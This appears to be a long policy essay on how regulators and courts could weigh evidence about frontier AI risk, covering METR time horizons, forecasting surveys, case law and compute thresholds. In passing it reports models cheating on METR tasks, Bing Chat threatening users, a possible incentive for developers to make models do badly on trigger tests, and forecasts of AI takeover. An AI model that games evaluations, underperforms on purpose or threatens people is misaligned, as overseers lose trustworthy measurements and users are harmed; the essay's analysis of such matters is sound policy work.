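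| Treatment of the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

The highest of the three estimates is at least 24 times the lowest. That gap came from a decision about marking, but progress would take more than a year to produce one that size, even at the fastest doubling time in METR's January table. METR said none of the three was a robust measurement. An official who quoted only one of them in court would be misleading the court.

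### Benchmarks and ordinary work

Some sceptics accept METR's arithmetic but deny that it means much. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a very small, biased sample of METR's peers. METR largely concedes the first point, since its tasks are self-contained, unlike almost all jobs. The November update added more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models were asked to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the article, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the failures.

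OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that, on real work from the company's own researchers, its agents' success rate rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian summary, notes OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they delegated as the models improved.

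Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at an 80% success rate, AI can handle real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long. The gap exists partly because METR's testers are new to each task, and an expert who already knows the project might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave the benchmark horizons three or four times as long.

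Naam also says that OpenAI's real-world horizon has grown much more slowly than the forecasts, which seems to conflict with a success rate that doubled in seven months. A crude calculation using METR's formula suggests that both descriptions could be right. It treats OpenAI's two groups of tasks as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long. The 50% horizon then rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. On these figures, the agents would have become much better at sometimes finishing long jobs but hardly any better at reliably finishing short ones. However, each curve is fitted to only two data points, and the 80% figures lie outside the range of the data.

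Which success rate matters depends on the danger. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argues that 50% is a low bar that doesn't show a model is reliable. He is surely right where employers are concerned. But a criminal who can easily try hundreds of networks doesn't need reliability, and a model that breaks into half of them is already a disaster. Reliability matters more to someone who needs months and scarce materials for each attempt at making a virus. The regulator should decide which attacker she is worried about before picking the success rate.

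### Does general ability track danger?

METR's tasks don't directly measure what models can do with viruses. When METR applied its method to other fields, it found that horizons differed by orders of magnitude. Horizons in mathematics were similar to those on its original tasks, but horizons on tasks that require a model to use a computer visually were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee. Horizons grew exponentially in the other fields too, but their levels differed so much that nobody can infer the horizon in one field from the horizon in another. The biology trial gives a similar reason for caution, because models that did very well on virology questions barely helped novices in the laboratory.

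A rising general trend makes it more plausible that a particular dangerous ability is rising, but shows little more than that. Stronger evidence requires a trend in the ability itself, which exists for cyber attacks. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months, or growing 2.8 times a year. In May 2026 it reported that the newest models were ahead of that trend. It also put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon, which covers software tasks generally, at 4.2 months. If the length of cyber tasks models could complete grew at that pace, it would increase about sevenfold in a year. Nobody has published a comparable series for what novices can do in a biology laboratory, because there has been only one large trial and a trend needs at least two.

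Even a trend in the right ability can be a poor guide to when models will cross a threshold. For example, a smooth curve of average task length would not have revealed the jump on AISI's hardest range, where GPT-5.6 Sol had no successes and the Astra models succeeded in every completed run.

### Will the trend speed up?

Many forecasts of catastrophe assume that AI will accelerate AI research, and that past trends therefore understate future progress. In November 2026 METR reported on how much this was happening inside Anthropic. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI probably caused most of the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted some of the key findings behind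 these conclusions, including the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress.

The reason progress has accelerated is in dispute. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, progress could slow when spending growth slows.

METR has also tried to measure AI research in dollars. It had six models try to improve an already highly optimised method for training a small language model, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that human contributors spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. METR then estimated the budget at which a model and a human would achieve the same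 improvement, above which the human is better value. These estimates ranged from zero to $3,300. On this one problem, the models METR tested were therefore useful for cheap improvements but worse value than people for expensive ones.

### A panel that assesses evidence

Since the trends leave so much uncertain, the regulator will probably turn to experts. The most official expert source is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after their 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. They wanted a shared scientific account of what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the report. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel.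 The writers have full discretion over the content, and the report makes no policy recommendations.

It describes the evidence on each risk, where researchers disagree, and what nobody has yet measured, but it doesn't give a single probability of catastrophe. For example, it treats a slowdown, a continuation and a sharp acceleration of progress by 2030 as all plausible.

The report's cautious approach may frustrate a regulator, but it is close to what the EU court wanted from scientific advice in *Pfizer*. A judge can follow the reasoning from each study to the conclusion and check whether the study supports it. The EU's scientific panel, which can alert the Commission to a risky model, also has to give reasons. Because of its caution, the report supports the claim that serious harm is possible and that informed people take that possibility seriously, but not the claim that a model with ten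 times the compute will probably cause such harm.

Whoever weighs this evidence has to avoid counting it twice. When an expert panel reports on a biology trial, its report adds a judgment of the trial's quality but no new experimental results.

### A survey that counts opinions

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict, asks its expert panel on AI for numerical forecasts rather than an agreed text. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, and people from industry and policy. They answer repeated rounds of questions with definite dates, alongside "superforecasters", people who have been unusually accurate in past forecasting contests. The institute reports the median forecast, with half the answers above it and half below.

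In the round of April and May 2026, the median respondent saw an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. Assuming that it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The definition required AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A model could help someone attack a power grid without meeting that standard, so these dates offer little support to a company fighting the regulator's order.

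Survey forecasts can be scored against what happens, unlike a panel's report. In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. One such miss proves little, because events with an 8.6% chance happen about one time in twelve. But the institute has since said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its current panel is also substantially underestimating progress.

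In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most of those surveyed didn't expect AI to do this before 2030, but a model apparently already had. A regulator could therefore argue that, by the experts' own estimates, the risk is five times higher than they thought.

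Forecasters have underestimated how quickly models would improve on tests, but it doesn't follow that they have underestimated the risk of harm. The experts gave the 1.5% figure while imagining a more distant future, and they might have lowered it had they known how soon models would pass the test and how little would happen afterwards. When Parry and colleagues showed forecasters the results of the laboratory trial, far more lowered their estimates of an outbreak than raised them. Forecasts of major AI-enabled epidemics can't yet be checked against a track record, because there have been none.

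#### How many opinions are there really?

Agreement among a hundred experts is weaker evidence than it sounds, because many of them read the same charts. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz describes how the forecasting group AI Futures Project and several prominent researchers revised their predictions after METR's report on Anthropic. A judge should hesitate to treat those revisions as separate confirmations of the report.

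Statisticians have a simple formula for this. If n experts' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their average opinion is as informative as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. With 100 experts and a correlation of 0.5, the answer is about two. Adding another thousand barely changes it. Nobody knows the true correlation among AI forecasters, but it is certainly above zero, so she gains more from finding experts who work from different evidence than from collecting more signatures.

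### Prominent names on both sides

In September 2026, more than 20 researchers warned in a paper that AI could start to develop too fast for people to control. They included Bengio, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. According to the magazine Exame, they wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects lasting months.

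METR's figures are compatible with that. If Astra can do tasks of about 40 hours and its horizon doubles at even the slowest of METR's rates, the horizon will exceed 400 hours, or about two and a half months of work, by mid-2028. But the crude estimate from OpenAI's internal tasks is a horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes, which would reach only about 40 hours by then if it doubled every five months. Most of the disagreement between the alarmed and the sceptical is therefore about whether benchmark tasks resemble real research, and a court could ask both sides' experts to address that question.

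Pachocki and Clark have seen evidence inside their companies that outsiders haven't. They also have financial interests, although it isn't obvious which way these would bias their views. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, so its agreement with the September paper isn't agreement between two unrelated groups of scientists.

According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said in November that AI was on course for very rapid progress, with a potential takeover within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause. Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a realistic possibility but worries that some people are overreacting to noisy observations. Forecasts from serious people like these can be worth hearing before anyone can test them, but predictions of an unprecedented event have no known error rate.

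The same is true of confident scepticism. Marcus and Witkin give good reasons for distrusting METR's chart, but those reasons are not evidence that dangerous models are far away. Naam's argument is more useful to a company because it offers a rival measurement. However, he raised OpenAI's success rates to account for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and an opponent could dispute how much he raised them.

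### How a court weighs experts who disagree

In an American trial, the judge first decides whether an expert may testify. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to consider whether the expert's method can be tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what its known or potential error rate is, and whether the field accepts it. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), it added that a judge may reject an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's own say-so. The UK Supreme Court similarly held in *Kennedy v Cordia* (2016) that an expert's unsupported assertion carries no weight.

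An agency defending a rule has an easier time. The court generally reviews the agency's record, and in *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989) the US Supreme Court held that when specialists disagree, an agency may rely on the reasonable opinions of its own qualified experts, even if judges would find opposing views more persuasive. In *Pfizer*, the EU institutions could also depart from their committee's advice, provided they gave reasons of the same scientific level. In both cases, officials cannot rely only on how many experts take each side, or ignore those who dissent.

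The method behind METR's time horizons is fairly good. METR publishes its code, has publicly corrected its own mistake and explains its errors more thoroughly than most of its critics do. Its independence is good but incomplete. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that METR is funded mainly by private philanthropies and accepts free computing credits, but no money, from the big AI companies. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says this review changed none of its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information. It tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

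The redacted report on Anthropic is harder to use because a judge can see METR's conclusion and its confidence interval but not some of the findings that most influenced that conclusion. The judge would have to rely on METR's reputation, which is the sort of reliance *Joiner* was meant to discourage. A regulator who wants to build a case on the report should try to obtain the full version and let the company's experts read it under a confidentiality order.

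A survey median has the opposite problem. Its error rate can be measured, at least on questions that have been settled, but no one can cross-examine it. She should give the court the spread of answers along with the median, and the experts' written reasons if they are available. If half a panel says 0.01% and the other half says 5%, the median hides a disagreement that the judge needs to know about.

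To narrow such disputes, a judge in an English court can order the opposing experts to meet without the lawyers and write down what they agree on, what they don't, and why. METR's researchers and Naam would probably agree that models are improving quickly at tasks a computer can mark, and that they perform much worse on messier work. They would disagree about how soon performance on messier work will catch up. The regulator could then ask whether the danger she fears depends on messy work. Growing a virus in an unfamiliar laboratory is extremely messy, but taking over a network has a clear finish that a computer can check, so for cyber attacks the benchmark may be a better guide than Naam's office data.

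## Keeping the evidence current and open to review

While the experts argue about which trend to use, the regulator's evidence is getting older. The laboratory trial of novices ran from June to August 2025, but Hong and colleagues didn't publish the results until February 2026. If models' ability doubles every four months, which is close to AISI's estimate for METR's 80% time horizon, that six-month delay corresponds to growth by a factor of

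2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8

If she then spends two years drafting her rule, consulting the industry and adopting it, ability grows by a further factor of

2^(24/4) = 64

The two delays together come to a factor of about 181.

### What a factor of 64 means

These numbers are very sensitive to the doubling time. The table applies four of the estimates that an expert might defend in court.

| Doubling time | Basis | Growth in six months | Growth in two years |
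|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | AISI's cyber tasks, December 2025 | 1.7 times | 8 times |
| 6.5 months | METR's trend since 2019 | 1.9 times | 13 times |
| 4 months | Close to AISI's estimate for METR's 80% horizon | 2.8 times | 64 times |
| 2.9 months | METR's trend since 2024 | 4.2 times | about 300 times |

Even if 64 is right, it describes the length of the tasks that models can complete, so it doesn't mean that models are 64 times as dangerous. Under METR's formula, with the β of 0.6 used earlier for Claude Opus 4.6, a horizon 64 times as long multiplies the odds of success on a single task by 64^0.6, or about 12. A model that used to succeed 10% of the time would succeed 57% of the time, but one that already succeeded 90% of the time would only rise to 99%. Nobody has shown that novices' success in a laboratory follows this curve.

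The calculation does show that some evidence goes out of date much faster than other evidence. If a model once took over a simulated network, that remains true, and later models can probably do it too. Evidence that a model failed can go out of date quickly. For example, the Astra models soon completed the range that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to complete. The age of the evidence is therefore a bigger problem for a company that relies on the 2025 biology trial to show that models don't help novices than for a government that relies on a successful attack.

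Evidence of uplift can also become outdated in a way that favours the company. If a 2026 trial finds that a new model doubles novices' success, and a year later anyone can download an equally helpful model, the regulator would have to repeat the comparison with the downloadable model included in the baseline.

She can't run an eight-week laboratory trial every four months, but she can give each new model the same written test that the trial's models took. A much higher score would be a good reason to doubt that the trial's results still apply to current models. She couldn't use the score to estimate the new uplift, because the written tests have been poor predictors of success in the laboratory.

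### The date that matters in court

Courts usually ask whether a measure was justified on the day the government adopted it. In *Alpharma*, the Court of First Instance held that a company could challenge the EU institutions' assessment only with facts that "were or should have been available to them" at the time. The institutions banned the antibiotic in December 1998, and Alpharma cited a scientific committee's remark from May 2001 that nobody had thoroughly evaluated the drug's specific risks beforehand. Under the court's rule, a later document can show that the institutions made a mistake only if they could have known its contents when they acted.

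Because of the words "should have been", officials can't ignore inconvenient research. According to the Court of First Instance, the institutions had to consider the most recent international results but did not have to wait for a broader committee report due in mid-1999. If the regulator adopts an EU measure on 1 June, she has to address a trial published on 20 May. A trial published on 10 June can't be used to annul the measure or to defend it.

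American agencies face a similar restriction. The Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Chenery* (1943) that an agency must defend its decision on the grounds it gave at the time, and in *Camp v. Pitts* (1973) that courts should review the record the agency already had. An agency that issued a compute rule in June 2026 would have had to reopen the rule to fill a gap in its record with evidence from July's attack on Hugging Face.

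Congress has more freedom than an agency to rely on evidence gathered after it acts. When *Turner* returned to the Supreme Court in 1997, the justices considered evidence that the parties had collected after Congress passed the law. A court might therefore strike down an agency's rule but uphold an Act of Congress with the same weak record.

Reopening a rule to add evidence also delays it. Under *Portland Cement v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a federal appeals court decision, an agency can't base a rule on critical data that only the agency knows. If it adds an important new study, it may have to publish the study and invite comments again. The evidence becomes outdated in the meantime: a capability that doubles every four months grows by a factor of 1.4 during a 60-day comment period. An agency that reopened its record for every new model would never finish, so at some point it has to stop collecting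 evidence and decide.

### When the facts change afterwards

A measure that is lawful when adopted may not stay lawful. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924) concerned rent control in Washington, where the First World War had caused a housing shortage. In 1919, Congress passed a two-year law creating a commission with power to cut rents. Congress extended the law in 1921 and again in May 1922, when it declared that the emergency still existed. That August, the commission cut rents at the Chastleton apartment house, and the building's new owners sued.

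Justice Holmes's opinion in *Block v. Hirsh* (1921), reproduced on FindLaw, upheld the original law but warned that a legislature's statement of the facts may not be conclusive. In *Chastleton* he added that a declaration about the future "can be no more than prophecy", and that a law that depends on an emergency may stop operating when the emergency ends. The government was employing fewer people in Washington, and builders had apparently added housing. When the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 1924, it thought the law had lapsed, but it needed to know about conditions in 1922, so it sent the case back for evidence.

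A compute law that begins by declaring an AI emergency could therefore become vulnerable to legal challenge over time. *Chastleton* would matter less for a law that needs only a rational basis.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Shelby County, Alabama v. Holder* (2013) shows what can happen when a legislature renews a law without updating it. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 required some states and counties to get federal approval before changing their voting rules. Congress's formula covered places that had used literacy tests or similar devices in November 1964 and where fewer than half of eligible people had registered or voted in that year's presidential election. The requirement was due to expire after five years, but Congress kept renewing it. In 2006 Congress extended it for another 25 years with a formula that still used figures from the 1960s and early 1970s.

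The U.S. Supreme Court struck the formula down by five votes to four. Congress had collected a great deal of new evidence before the 2006 renewal but had not used it to decide which places to cover. By 2009, the racial gap in registration and turnout was smaller in the originally covered states than nationwide. In dissent, Justice Ginsburg compared the decision to throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm because you aren't getting wet.

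Her objection would apply to compute oversight too. If a measure prevents disasters, officials will have fewer disasters to cite when they try to justify renewing it. They would need evidence of what the measure did, such as a dangerous training run that a notice helped them find in time.

The majority's reasoning depended partly on the equal status of the states, so it doesn't apply directly to a rule about companies. But a FLOP threshold could become outdated as the voting formula did. Pistillo and colleagues cite four- to fivefold annual growth in the largest training run, which compounds to 64- to 125-fold in three years. A limit that once applied only to the most advanced model would then apply to many ordinary ones. If the legislature renewed the old number after collecting evidence only about the newest models, it would repeat Congress's mistake.

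### The German pandemic ruling

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2021) considered both the original forecast and what happened later. In April 2021, the German parliament passed an "emergency brake" against COVID-19. Mondaq's *Situation of Extreme Danger* explains that restrictions began in a district two days after its seven-day infection rate exceeded 100. People could meet only a limited number of others and had to stay home from 10 p.m. The law was due to expire by the end of June.

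The court upheld it. When a measure seriously interferes with fundamental rights, the state can't simply resolve every uncertainty against the people affected. But the legislature was trying to save lives and the science was unsettled, so it needed only a tenable assessment of the available information. The legislature had plenty of information about the danger. On 22 April there were 5,049 COVID-19 patients in intensive care, and only 6.9% of the population had received two doses of vaccine. The court deferred more to the legislature on the less certain question of how well each restriction would work.

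According to the Federal Constitutional Court, a forecast that turns out to be wrong doesn't make the original law unsuitable, but the law can become unconstitutional for the future if its assumptions no longer hold. The longer a law remains in force, the less the legislature can rely on an uncertain forecast if it could have obtained better evidence. The court found that Parliament had done enough because it had assigned a public health institute to collect data and the law was short-lived. Parliament had also let the government exempt vaccinated people by ordinance, which the government did on 8 May.

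A regulator could use this reasoning to defend acting on a trend line in 2026, but she would struggle to defend acting on the same trend line in 2030 if she had never commissioned another trial. The court's deference was also controversial. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil-liberties group, observed that a test of whether measures are justifiable has less force in a pandemic, when many things seem justifiable. The same could be true of AI, and a company would point out that AI officials have no measure of danger comparable to the daily infection counts available to German officials.

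Lex-Atlas: Covid-19's *Final Decisions on the Federal Emergency Brake* adds that courts often know more than the legislature did because they rule later, but that the German judges had ruled too quickly to have this advantage. In a compute case, the judges might have three years of new evidence. Under the date rule, they could not use most of it to decide whether the measure was lawful at the start, but they might need it to decide whether the measure should continue.

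In *Agrarproduktion Staebelow* (2006), which concerned the slaughter of cattle after a case of mad cow disease, the EU's Court of Justice also said that the institutions must ensure rules are amended when new information changes the perception of a risk or shows that milder measures would contain it. In *Geller v. FCC* (1979), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., relied on *Chastleton* when it made the agency reconsider rules whose original reason might have disappeared. A company that has missed its chance to challenge a compute rule may therefore be able to ask for a new decision based on new evidence.

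### What *Loper Bright* changed

In the United States, the age of the evidence and what the agency's statute allows are separate questions. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* (1984), which had required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide what the statute means, though they may consider the agency's view and must respect any discretion that Congress gave the agency.

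Chief Justice Roberts noted that judges must still defer to agencies on facts and policy. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Court reaffirmed the deference to scientific predictions it had shown in *Baltimore Gas*.

Suppose Congress lets an agency demand reports about training runs that pose a "significant risk". A judge would decide whether "significant" refers to the risk to each person or to the expected number of deaths, a question *Benzene* left open. The judge would then defer to the agency on whether the cyber tests and incidents established such a risk. Better evidence could support that finding but would not change what the statute means. Congress could avoid some of the dispute by telling the agency to set the reporting threshold itself.

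*Loper Bright*'s effect on BIS is less certain, because the case interpreted the general statute on judicial review, and Congress has exempted export controls from that statute. A court might still decide for itself whether BIS's powers cover remote access to chips, but it would need another legal basis.

### Writing updates into the law

An expiry date forces the legislature to look at a measure again, but it can also end a useful measure by accident. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share data about cyber threats, lapsed on 30 September 2025 as a funding dispute shut down the federal government. Congress revived it in November, though nothing about the threats had changed in the meantime. Congress also renewed the rent law and the Voting Rights Act on doubtful or outdated facts, even though both had expiry dates. A better clause would allow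 renewal only after an independent body had published a new assessment and the legislature had explained how it had used that assessment.

Scheduled reassessment avoids a sudden lapse. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to examine the evidence every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend whether to change definitions such as "frontier model". The legislature can ignore the recommendation. A year is also a long time if ability doubles every four months, because it would grow eightfold between reviews. But an annual review is realistic for officials who have to read the studies, and companies would struggle to comply with definitions that changed every few months.

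The EU's AI Act lets the Commission change the 10^25 threshold by delegated act, which is secondary law that doesn't require the full legislative process. Parliament and the governments of the member states have three months to object, and they can extend this by another three. That is much faster than amending the Act, though ability could still grow by a factor of 2.8 while the Commission waited. Delegated acts are under less democratic control, so the EU treaties allow the legislature to delegate only non-essential elements of a law. The Commission can adjust a number this way, but it probably couldn't add a duty for cloud providers to name their customers.

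A legislature could also tie a duty to a test result, as the German law tied restrictions to the infection rate. The Federal Constitutional Court accepted that trigger because the rate gave the earliest warning of rising infections, a public institute published it daily, and people could find out when the rules would apply. A compute law could require reports of large training runs once any model had completed a particular cyber range, so the government would not need to predict when that ability would appear.

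Such a trigger would be hard to design for AI. For the government to be informed before training, a result from one developer's model would have to activate duties for everyone's later training runs. Developers would have a reason to make their models do badly on the test, and whoever wrote the test would effectively decide when the law applied. Ending the duty would be even harder. German infection rates fell, and no district was applying the restrictions after 11 June 2021. AI ability is unlikely to fall, so the law would need another condition for ending the duty, such as evidence that defenders could reliably stop the attacks.

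### Who made the evidence

Up-to-date evidence often comes from the companies that the measure would affect. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, Microsoft's AI assistant for browsing the web. After its release in February 2023, it sometimes threatened users, but Microsoft never published a report on the technical and organisational choices behind this behaviour. The paper also quotes legal advice warning companies that an opponent could use written records of dangers in court. A lack of written concerns in a developer's files is therefore poor evidence that its staff weren't worried.

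Companies may also exaggerate, as sceptics accused Anthropic of doing. The regulator can't know which incentive is stronger, so she should ask for the transcripts, the scoring rules and the number of failed attempts. Independent experts may have interests too. Casper and colleagues complain that a prominent 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy had seventeen authors, five of whom had industry affiliations that the article didn't disclose. A judge would want to know about those affiliations, even though they don't refute the article.

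The best way to address doubts about motive is to have someone else repeat the test. This is fairly easy with cyber ranges as long as the model is still available, but developers may retire a model before a laboratory trial of it ends. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) of its publicly released models, but this helps outsiders only if the company also gives them access. The regulator should therefore record the exact model version, safeguards and token budget for every test, and require the developer to keep the model available to testers as long as any measure depends on the result.

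### Secret evidence and the right to answer it

Some secrecy is justified. If officials publish their hardest biology questions, developers may train on them and attackers may learn from them. Publishing intelligence about a foreign hacking group may reveal the source. But when officials publish nothing, as with the order of June 2026, outsiders cannot tell a strong case from a weak one.

How much a company can see depends on whether the government is making a general rule or acting against that company. In *Alpharma*, the Court of First Instance held that the right to be heard in proceedings against a specific person doesn't extend to general legislation, even when the legislation directly affects an identifiable company. An EU cloud provider may therefore have no right to comment on a compute regulation before it is adopted. An American provider would usually have the right to comment on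 an ordinary agency rule and to see the critical data.

An order against a single company also requires giving that company a chance to respond to the evidence. *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) concerned President Obama's order that a Chinese-owned company sell wind farms near a naval training area in Oregon. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the government first had to show the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond, but did not have to reveal classified material. EU law can go further. In *ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013), about a man refused entry to the UK, the Court of Justice held that the authorities must tell the person the essence of the grounds against him. In *Kadi* (2013), about a man on a terrorism sanctions list, it held that if the authorities won't give the court their evidence, the judges must decide using only the evidence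 they have.

The regulator can protect most real secrets without hiding her whole case. She could publish the type of task, the number of runs, the success rate and its confidence interval, and let the company's experts read the transcripts under a confidentiality order. In Britain, a judge can hear sensitive evidence in a closed hearing, where a security-cleared special advocate represents the excluded party's interests. But the advocate generally can't discuss that evidence with the company, so closed evidence is most vulnerable to technical errors that the company's engineers could spot. For example, the engineers couldn't point out that an alleged attack used a flaw that had already been repaired.

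### Should a government act in order to find out?

So far, the regulator has needed evidence before she could impose a duty, but Casper and colleagues argue that some duties should come first. They distinguish "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from "process" regulation, which governs how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a requirement for nutrition labels is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a reason to delay substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing information.

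Their list of 15 goals includes registering advanced models, reporting incidents, and having developers document how much compute they use, who provides it and where it is. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that supports AI regulation, makes the same argument in *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024). It argues that even if current safety tests were worthless, the government could still require analysis and reports, which would help it write better rules later.

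Some who want strong evidence before AI is regulated may still accept disclosure requirements. The 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticise calls for a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policy, which may not include reporting requirements. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter AI safety bill in 2024 and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. A year later he signed SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure.

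The serious objection to this argument is that if officials may collect data because they know too little, they can always ask for more, and the most intrusive inspection will usually teach them the most. They can also use any result to justify inspection, by claiming that an alarming finding shows it was necessary or that finding nothing means they need to look harder.

Casper and colleagues address a related worry, that reporting will lead to tougher regulation. They argue that this will happen only if the information persuades policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. That is a good answer to a company that fears what officials might learn, but it doesn't help a customer who objects to officials having the data at all. They also call the extra paperwork "practically negligible" compared with AI's risks to society, but the size of those risks is what the evidence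 is supposed to establish. Their case is stronger if it rests on the paperwork being little work in itself.

Supreme Court precedent both limits and supports an agency's power to demand records without evidence of wrongdoing. In *FTC v. American Tobacco* (1924), Justice Holmes refused to let an agency go on a "fishing expedition" through companies' private papers in the hope of finding evidence of a crime. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Court said that an agency may investigate merely because it wants assurance that nobody is breaking the law, as long as its demand is within its authority, reasonably specific and relevant to the inquiry. Neither case allows an agency to treat its lack of information as proof of danger.

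To avoid the circularity, the regulator should say beforehand what she wants to learn and what result would end the duty. For example, she could require notices of large training runs for two years and let the duty expire unless the notices had changed which models officials tested or how early they tested them. She should also explain why she can't get the information less intrusively. If she wants to know whether public models help novices grow a virus, she can pay for a trial without intruding on anyone's business. But she can't learn from public models that a company is about to train a much larger one, or what it is doing with an unreleased model like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

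## Matching the evidence to the oversight measure

Suppose the judge accepts everything the regulator says about the danger: models can take over a hardened test network, agents have attacked a real company, and the next model will probably be more capable. The cloud provider can still ask how giving the regulator its customers' names would prevent an attack. More evidence about hacking won't help her answer. She has to show fit, a link between the danger and the measure, and explain why a milder measure wouldn't work as well.

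### Does a larger training run make a more dangerous model?

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the standard argument that training compute is an indicator of risk. Models trained with more compute make smaller errors when they predict data. Models that make smaller errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to be riskier. Researchers have measured the effect of compute on prediction errors many times and call the pattern a scaling law. The relationship between capability and risk is much less consistent, because risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well their targets can defend themselves.

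Each step weakens the connection. Suppose that every step had a correlation of 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect relationship, and that nothing else linked compute to risk. The correlation between compute and risk would then be

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

and compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk between models (0.51 squared). The 0.8s are invented, but they show how compute can be a good guide to ability and a poor guide to danger. Heim and Koessler support compute thresholds, yet they call training compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

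The relationship with general ability is strong enough to measure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then modelled a model's capability C as

C = k ln F + b

where F is training compute, k measures how much extra compute helps, and b reflects the quality of the training methods. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, and got an average of 0.168. The regulator fears a model trained with ten times the compute of any before it. If the methods stayed the same, its score would rise by

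0.168 × ln 10 ≈ 0.39

GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 apart on this scale, so ten times the compute gives a little over a third of that improvement. It would also make the model's time horizon about four times as long, by the paper's rough conversion.

This is useful support for her forecast, but k comes from only twelve models in three families that are now old. The score also measures general ability, which is a poor guide to how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory.

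A better argument for watching the largest training runs is that new abilities tend to appear there first. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out that more efficient training lets small developers do what only large ones could do before, but also lets large developers do more with their budgets. The biggest spenders therefore usually stay ahead and are the most likely to encounter a dangerous capability first. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing them helps with the most severe risks "at least for a time".

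### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

That time may be short. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need less next year. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, then after two years it is

10^26 / r^2

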